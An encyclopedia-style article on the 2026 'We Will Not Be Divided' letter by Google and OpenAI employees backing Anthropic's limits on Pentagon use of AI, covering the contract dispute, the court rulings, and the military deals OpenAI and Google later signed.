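# "We Will Not Be Divided": the 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees backing Anthropic's limits on military use

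## What were Anthropic and the Pentagon fighting about?

"We Will Not Be Divided" is an open letter by employees of Google and OpenAI, open for signature from 26 February 2026. It asked the two companies to hold to limits on military AI that a competitor, Claude developer Anthropic, was then defending against the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The Trump administration calls the department the "Department of War".

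Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over a contract clause. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, which became known as its red lines: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

### The contracts and the clause

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The contracts were for "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. US intelligence and defence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had run Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, since March 2025, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District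 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concern about those bans at the time, and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

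Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the bans, so they depended entirely on the wording of the contract.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" terms, under which the supplier sets no limits beyond the law. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft clauses for three months from early December.

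Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered his acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. The deadline applied to Pentagon officials, not suppliers, but any company selling AI to the Pentagon could expect to face the clause eventually. Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

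### Anthropic's reasons

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) set out the company's case on 26 February. Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two red lines.

The surveillance dispute is about gaps in the law. Anthropic supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can automatically combine them into a picture of any person's life, for many people at once. Amodei believed that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared. In his emails to the Pentagon, he had also raised a more technical worry that Claude might collect more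 information about Americans than its user intended.

The argument over weapons is mainly about engineering. Amodei defended partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and allowed that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objected that current models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails do not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted. Better models and oversight could therefore eventually remove this red line, while removing the one on surveillance would require new legislation.

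This position is narrower than the public quarrel suggested. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Officials mostly did not defend the two uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He added that such surveillance is illegal, and that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement either.

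The Pentagon objected to a supplier writing the rule. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the fate of the armed forces belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Despite the invective, he had a serious constitutional point. Congress and the courts set the limits on what soldiers may do, and the officials who give the orders answer to an elected president, while the executives who write a usage policy don't answer to voters. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues more calmly that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with accountable officials, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology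 creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Michael gave a practical example of this worry. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A defence official would understandably object to that. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California lawsuit, was not persuaded by either complaint. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use in question.

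Parnell said mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If so, "all lawful uses" already excluded it, and Anthropic's exception should have made little difference to the Pentagon. But if Amodei was right about purchased data, some mass surveillance is legal, and Parnell's assurance covered less than it seemed to. In either case, the Pentagon could still object that somebody has to interpret even a redundant clause, perhaps in the middle of an operation, and that it did not want a contractor to do so.

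### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from defence work. Hegseth warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

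Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. A defender of Hegseth could reply that both addressed the risk that Anthropic might withhold a product the Pentagon had come to rely on. The Pentagon could remove that risk by taking control of the supply or by doing without the product. This seems a fair description of bargaining power, but it doesn't fit well with the statute Hegseth later cited, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

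Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed him about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

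### In court

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes and one of them sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sided provisionally with Anthropic in March. On 27 August she ruled that the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation were unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. The D.C. Circuit, however, declined in April to suspend the second designation, citing "an active military conflict", and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November.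 That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The judges disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The statute before Lin requires an "adversary". The one before the appeals court, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is considerably broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

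They also saw the facts differently. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude itself. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had examined one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and concluded that it happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. She also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

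On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it deemed essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI. But Michael's memo justifying the first designation helps Anthropic's case. It lists, among the reasons the risk had grown, that the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", though a supplier's press relations have no obvious bearing on whether its software is safe.

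Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI vendor it likes. So even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept the red lines in a contract, and it could still seek the same capabilities, without the two exceptions, from Google or OpenAI.

### What Google's employees had to build on

Google employees had protested their company's military work before. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy of never building technology for warfare. Some resigned. That June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in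 2019.

A few days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The employees now had a public commitment they could hold Google to, but they had not won everything they asked for. Pichai said in the same announcement that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

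Google removed the list in February 2025. In a post announcing the revised principles, Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. Five months later Google accepted its Pentagon award. When the dispute with Anthropic became public, Google's employees could point to a protest that had worked, but the company no longer had explicit bans on weapons and surveillance.

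## What did the letter ask for, and who signed it?

In a short letter, the signers asked only that the leaders of Google and OpenAI deny the Pentagon the two uses that Anthropic had refused. They did not ask Google to restore its old bans, or either company to stop working for the military.

### The text

The signers begin by writing that the Pentagon is threatening to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic "tailor its model to the military's needs", and to label the company a supply-chain risk. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reproduces the passage. The Pentagon had made both threats, and Hegseth carried out the second on 27 February.

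The signers also called the threats retaliation "for Anthropic sticking to their red lines". The retaliation claim that later succeeded before Judge Lin was slightly different, because it concerned Anthropic's public criticism of the government. A defender of the Pentagon could agree that the threats were a response to Anthropic keeping its red lines without calling them retaliation, much as Judge Katsas did.

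The signers then turn to their own employers, writing that the Pentagon is negotiating with both companies to get the permission Anthropic refused, and wants to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The negotiations did take place. It is harder to prove that the Pentagon used this tactic, but officials had been telling reporters that the other companies were more willing to compromise. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), from 15 February, reports an official's claim that one of Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and that the other two were showing more flexibility than Anthropic. Four days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official was confident the remaining two would also agree, though other sources said this was much less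 certain. The officials may have believed what they said, but their comments meant that each company could read in the press that its competitors were about to give in, which is the fear the signers describe.

The signers hope their leaders will "put aside their differences and stand together" and "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands for permission to use the companies' models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

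The Pentagon would have disputed this account of its demands, since it had not explicitly asked for either use. The signers were describing what the demands would allow. Whether that was fair depends largely on whether Amodei was right that some mass surveillance of Americans is legal.

The word "continue" implies that Google and OpenAI had been refusing. This was roughly right for classified deployment (running a model on secret government networks), since neither company had yet agreed to terms. OpenAI told Axios that classified work would require a new or modified agreement. On the evening of 26 February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons and called these limits "our main red lines", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Google declined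 to comment, so outsiders had little sign that its leaders were refusing anything.

On unclassified networks, Google's employees may have been asking their company to continue a refusal it had never made. Axios reported that by mid-February Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work, and that the Pentagon was insisting on "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work too. Axios described that standard as "hardly relevant" to unclassified work, and the military does run its most sensitive intelligence and battlefield operations on secret systems. But the standard could still matter on unclassified networks, because an analyst could combine purchased location records without using any classified material.

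### Two uses and no more

The request covers surveillance only of people in the United States. It does not object to the military work that Anthropic accepted, including foreign intelligence and partly autonomous weapons. The signers do not say what they will do if their leaders ignore them. Some Google employees had resigned over Project Maven in 2018, but the letter contains no threat to resign or to refuse particular projects.

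On 27 February unions and worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a separate letter with broader demands, asking those companies to reject the Pentagon's terms. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes their warning that Hegseth would gain the ability to surveil communities "here and abroad". They also demanded transparency about contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its border and immigration agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) connects this demand to earlier employee campaigns over President Trump's deportations.

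Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 civil society groups, thought Anthropic's limits were too weak to celebrate. Its executive director, Nicole Van Rooijen, told Bloomberg Government that the limits were "a bare minimum of responsible conduct". The letter's signers had asked for the same limits, so her criticism applies to them as well.

The organisers reply that a narrow request can unite people who disagree about much else. An employee who wants no military work at all can sign alongside one who would happily build targeting software as long as a person approves each strike. A narrow request makes sense if the number of signatures matters most.

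The signers define neither use, which left employers a good deal of room to claim that they had complied. An officer who watches a group of drones and can call them off is exercising some "human oversight", even if nobody decides on each attack. A company could likewise promise to prevent "domestic mass surveillance" while permitting the bulk analysis of purchased data that worried Amodei.

### Why sign together?

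The signers write that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and they want to create "shared understanding and solidarity". Game theorists would call this a coordination problem. A small example with illustrative numbers shows when their reasoning holds and when it fails.

Suppose Google and OpenAI must each refuse or accept the Pentagon's terms without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the company making the choice.

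| | The other company refuses | The other company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | 3 | 0 |
| **Accept** | 2 | 1 |

Both companies do best if both refuse. But a company that refuses alone gets nothing, because it loses the work and the Pentagon gets a model anyway. Let *p* be the probability that the other company refuses. Refusing is worth 3*p* on average and accepting is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so refusing is better whenever *p* is above one half. Two companies that would both rather refuse may therefore both accept because each doubts that the other will refuse. A credible sign of the other's intentions could change both decisions.

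Now suppose that accepting alone is worth 4 instead of 2, because the company that gives in takes its rival's business. Accepting is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than refusing is worth, whatever *p* is. Even a company certain that its rival would refuse should accept, so knowing where others stand doesn't help.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon in February 2026 would have had to bargain with companies that held out together, as the signers hoped, or could have replaced Anthropic with a competitor. An official conceded to Axios that the military would find it difficult to replace Claude quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Lee (2026), writing for Business Insider, quotes a defence official who said of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now". But Claude had also been the only model on the Pentagon's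 classified systems, so removing Anthropic would leave a valuable place to fill, and Axios pointed out that OpenAI could end up taking it.

On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that one competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, had already agreed to "all lawful uses" terms for its model, Grok. If Google and OpenAI both held out, the Pentagon would still have Grok. Suppose this lowered the value of a joint refusal in the first example from 3 to 2. Refusing would then be worth 2*p* and accepting 1 + *p*, so refusing could at best match accepting. How much Grok weakened a joint refusal depends on how well it could replace the other models.

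A more basic problem is that the signers do not run their companies. Google's leaders needed to know whether Altman would refuse, and the letter showed them only that dozens of his employees hoped he would. Altman's memo was better evidence, though it committed him to nothing. The signatures could still have mattered indirectly if executives feared losing staff, but the signers had not said they would leave.

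People who think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI have more reason to object to this plan than to Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon can buy from another supplier when one refuses, but if all the best suppliers refuse together, private companies come much closer to holding the veto Hegseth complained about. The employees could answer that this veto would cover only two uses, both of which the Pentagon said it did not want.

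After Hegseth announced the designation, technology founders, engineers, investors and executives published *An Open Letter to the Department of War and Congress*, which HRD also describes. They urged the Pentagon to withdraw the designation and Congress to review such powers. The signers came from OpenAI, Slack, IBM and other companies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. They argued that a customer who cannot agree on terms with a supplier should normally part ways and work with a competitor. Both groups were defending Anthropic, but the founders' solution required a competitor to accept the Pentagon's terms, which the Google and OpenAI employees were trying to prevent.

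### Organisers and signatures

The letter's organisers described themselves as unpaid citizens with no affiliation to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that signers worked for Google or OpenAI, but let them stay anonymous in public. Lee reported that former employees could sign too, but the published totals are for current staff.

About half the signers had given their names by 27 February, according to Engadget. Readers have to rely on the organisers' checks for the rest. The organisers admitted errors, including one false signature, though a single false signature makes almost no difference to a total in the hundreds. Anonymity probably encouraged people who feared for their jobs to sign, but an anonymous signature puts less pressure on an employer than a named one.

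The letter gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* gave an early count on the letter's first day. Silberling (2026), in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*, gave another as the Pentagon's deadline approached, and Asim BN (2026), in *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, gave the totals the day after the deadline.

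| Date | Google | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | over 160 | over 40 | Axios |
| 27 February, before the deadline | over 300 | over 60 | Silberling |
| 27 February | almost 400 | the rest of over 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | Asim BN |
| 2 March, morning | 691 | 96 | The New American |

By early March, 796 Google employees and 98 OpenAI employees had signed, 894 in total. Fortune (2026) still put the combined figure at "nearly 900" on 10 March. Some accounts wrongly attribute all 900 signatures to Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* rounds the total up generously to "almost a thousand".

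Between 28 February and early March, the number of signatories from Google rose by 223 and the number from OpenAI by only five. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal late on 27 February, so its employees may have seen less point in asking it to refuse. Nearly everyone there who was willing to sign may also have already done so.

The signers were a small share of each company's workforce. Axios put the headcount of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at under 10,000, so about 0.4% of Alphabet's staff signed and at least about 1% of OpenAI's. A lower estimate of about 4,500 OpenAI employees would put its share at a little over 2%. Google's total was about a fifth of the roughly 4,000 signatures on the 2018 letter against Project Maven.

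The percentages are a poor measure of opinion, since employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter. The press counts also did not separate Google DeepMind from the rest of Google, though its researchers would be much harder to replace than most of the company's employees.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and the best-known person linked to the letter, probably did not sign it. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* claims that he personally endorsed it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that Dean had voiced support for Anthropic's position and that more than 100 Google AI employees had sent him a separate petition, which could explain the confusion.

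The letter came out before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. More than 200 people had signed it by the evening of 26 February, and *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company reached its agreement hours after Trump's order of the 27th. WrittenlyHub also misdates the letter to 28 February, and the Ukrainian news site Hvylya wrongly wrote that it "emerged just hours after" Altman announced the deal. The mistake seems to come from an article in The Atlantic, which Hvylya summarised elsewhere. The article counted nearly 100 OpenAI signers "as of Saturday afternoon", the 28th, but the letter was already public by then. More than 60 of OpenAI's 98 signers had signed before the company announced its deal.

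## How did OpenAI and Google respond?

OpenAI and Google both agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI agreed about a day after the letter opened for signature, and Google two months later. Both contracts mention the two uses that the signers wanted the companies to refuse. How far those passages restrain the Pentagon depends on their exact wording and on who controls the software that could block a forbidden request.

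### OpenAI's deal

In the 26 February memo endorsing Anthropic's red lines, Altman also described the contract he wanted. According to Axios, it would cover any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. Amodei wanted both uses excluded even where the law allowed them. Altman's formula excluded surveillance as illegal and weapons as unsuited to a model running in a remote data centre. The Pentagon could accept these exclusions without giving up "all lawful uses" terms.

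The next afternoon he told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack (the filters, classifiers and model training that block forbidden uses) and would not make the company override a model that refused a task. According to Goldman, leaders also told staff that foreign surveillance had troubled them most. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's red lines covered foreign surveillance.

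Altman announced the deal that night, about five hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that "we put them into our agreement". He asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

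### The published clauses

OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected. Most of the limits that follow restate rules the Pentagon already had.

The limit on autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause forbids nothing where no rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The clause also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment but does not ban such weapons. This partly addresses Amodei's objection that current models are unreliable, though the Pentagon would judge the test results itself.

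For intelligence work, the Pentagon agreed in OpenAI's original contract to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, and not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. This does not rule out monitoring with loose constraints, and "private information" may not include records that a broker sells to anyone who pays. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the wording left out location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Amodei was worried about the same gap in the law, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology confirmed to Fortune (2026) that no current law closes it.

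OpenAI's executives gave confusing answers about the military's use of commercial data. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, wrote on X that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) explained that she was wrong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. In a public question session that weekend, Mulligan said instead that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying datasets, but that the company's contract included a binding ban on mass domestic surveillance.

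During the same session, Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly dismissed the added restrictions as "window dressing".

### The amendment of 2 March

On Monday 2 March OpenAI published additional contract language. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to surveil US persons at home, and the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. Altman told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). He apologised for haste and poor communication but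 maintained that he had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a worse outcome.

The amendment was a substantive change. It covers purchased data and applies to domestic surveillance in general, without the word "mass". Read literally, that is broader than what the letter or Anthropic had asked for. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called it a "significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

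Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies collect a lot of information about Americans while targeting foreigners, and the government considers this "incidental" collection lawful. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the qualifier was a "get out of jail free card". In 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. A few months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it routinely did.

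This objection is stronger for some uses than for others. An official who asks a model to profile everyone in Chicago from purchased phone records could hardly call the surveillance unintentional, but an analyst searching a huge foreign-intelligence database that incidentally contains data on Americans might well. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, raised a different problem. He doubted that Pentagon lawyers would consider it "surveillance" to compile dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. The published text does not define the word.

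OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The published clauses do not include this promise. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that such a restriction would be in the contract, not a tweet. Carson did not believe the contract contained it, because the restriction would apparently keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence analysis during the war with Iran.

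### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI claimed that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It argued that contract wording is a weak safeguard on its own, and that it had added others.

OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud and will not install them on "edge" devices, such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The restriction rules out the most obvious arrangement, a weapon that carries its own model. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them over a data link to a weapon that attacks without further approval, although jamming and delay make this less practical in battle.

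OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It can run and update classifiers, which screen requests and refuse those that appear to cross a red line, and it may train the models not to comply. If this works as described, OpenAI can watch for misuse and block it after deployment, which Anthropic could not do. The Pentagon's agreement to this is odd, since similar restrictions trained into Claude later counted against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more; an OpenAI official told staff that Amodei had offended the department's leaders. Or perhaps OpenAI has less control than it describes. The published clauses never mention the safety stack, so outsiders cannot tell what happens if it blocks a lawful request. According to The Decoder, Altman acknowledged in March that OpenAI did not yet fully understand which safeguards secure deployment would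 need.

Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be involved. They could notice abuses that a filter misses, but a small team can hardly supervise a department with more than two million service members. Altman told staff on 3 March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to CNBC.

OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies, even if they later change. Kahn reports that Bullock accepted this for surveillance law but not for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy and the published text does not require it to keep the current one. Fixing the law in place would not have met Amodei's objection, which was to the law as it stood. The March amendment did more to address that objection.

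Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who defended the deal, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations" of contracts, because a supplier always depends to some extent on how the Pentagon reads them. That criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to the clauses OpenAI was promoting.

Altman also said he was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer to voters, and that he feared AI companies acting as though they had more power than the government. He added that he would also be terrified if the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. People who want elected officials to set the limits can defend OpenAI's deal because most of its contractual limits come from existing law. But they have reason to be uneasy about the safety stack, which lets a private company decide what the software will refuse.

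### The contract documents

OpenAI said that government rules barred it from publishing the whole contract. In September, The Intercept obtained through a public-records lawsuit more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The documents include OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February.

The document confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, but describes a role that the blog post played down. The engineers will help government staff set up and use the system, and can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which would be the natural place to check OpenAI's claims about monitoring. Biddle notes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the released Google and xAI documents have no such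 section. This is only weak evidence that those companies had less oversight, because the government had not yet released their classified agreements.

An earlier version of the contract required OpenAI to test and refine "mission models" for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was the Pentagon's draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew this hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, and eventually said that the document was not final. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) adds that The Intercept's request had excluded drafts, that nothing it received was labelled a draft, and that OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to some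 version of this amendment.

A Pentagon spokesman later said that the phrase was not in any "active" contract. This would be true even if OpenAI had accepted it on 6 February and the deal of 27 February had replaced it. OpenAI goes further and says it "has never agreed" to such language. The signed text would settle the question, but the Pentagon gave no date for releasing it, and the corresponding section of the February agreement is blacked out. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refuses, so control of the safety stack was at issue in the negotiations.

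### Google and the April letter

Google made no company statement backing Anthropic, although by April it was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Google was already supplying its Gemini models to the Pentagon's three million personnel on unclassified systems, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees also wanted Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board with employees on it.

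"We Will Not Be Divided" had asked for much less, because its signers could accept classified work that excluded two uses. The April signers had wider concerns, but their main argument was practical. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google could not see what the Pentagon did with its models there. Even if Google had won a complete ban on mass domestic surveillance, an analyst could use Gemini to combine the purchased location records of a whole city, and the company would have no log of the request and would probably learn of it only from a leak. Unless Google refused classified work, the employees wrote, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

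This solution would also deny the Pentagon help with classified logistics or cyber defence, uses that many employees might not mind. OpenAI claimed to have found a way to monitor classified use with its own classifiers and cleared staff, and Google's employees could have demanded the same. The Next Web quotes them as writing that refusal was "currently" the only guarantee, so better monitoring might have changed some minds.

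The letter's signatories had almost no time to persuade anyone. News of the letter appeared shortly after noon in Washington, and Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Some accounts date the signing to a day after the letter because the deal became public on 28 April.

### Google's terms

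Google has not published its contract, so its terms are known mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news site. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" either domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which here include target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

In some respects Google's clause covers more than OpenAI's clause on weapons. It names target selection, and it applies even where no law or policy requires human control. But "should not" is much weaker than "shall not". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Bullock thinks the phrase is not legally binding, so the Pentagon could do what Google had called unwelcome without breaching the contract. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center at New York University, added that "appropriate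 human oversight" need not mean that a person stands between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The grammar is also ambiguous. If "without appropriate human oversight" also qualifies "domestic mass surveillance", the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance that a human supervises.

The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", which addresses Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic. Google would have no contractual basis for objecting to a lawful operation that crossed one of the red lines.

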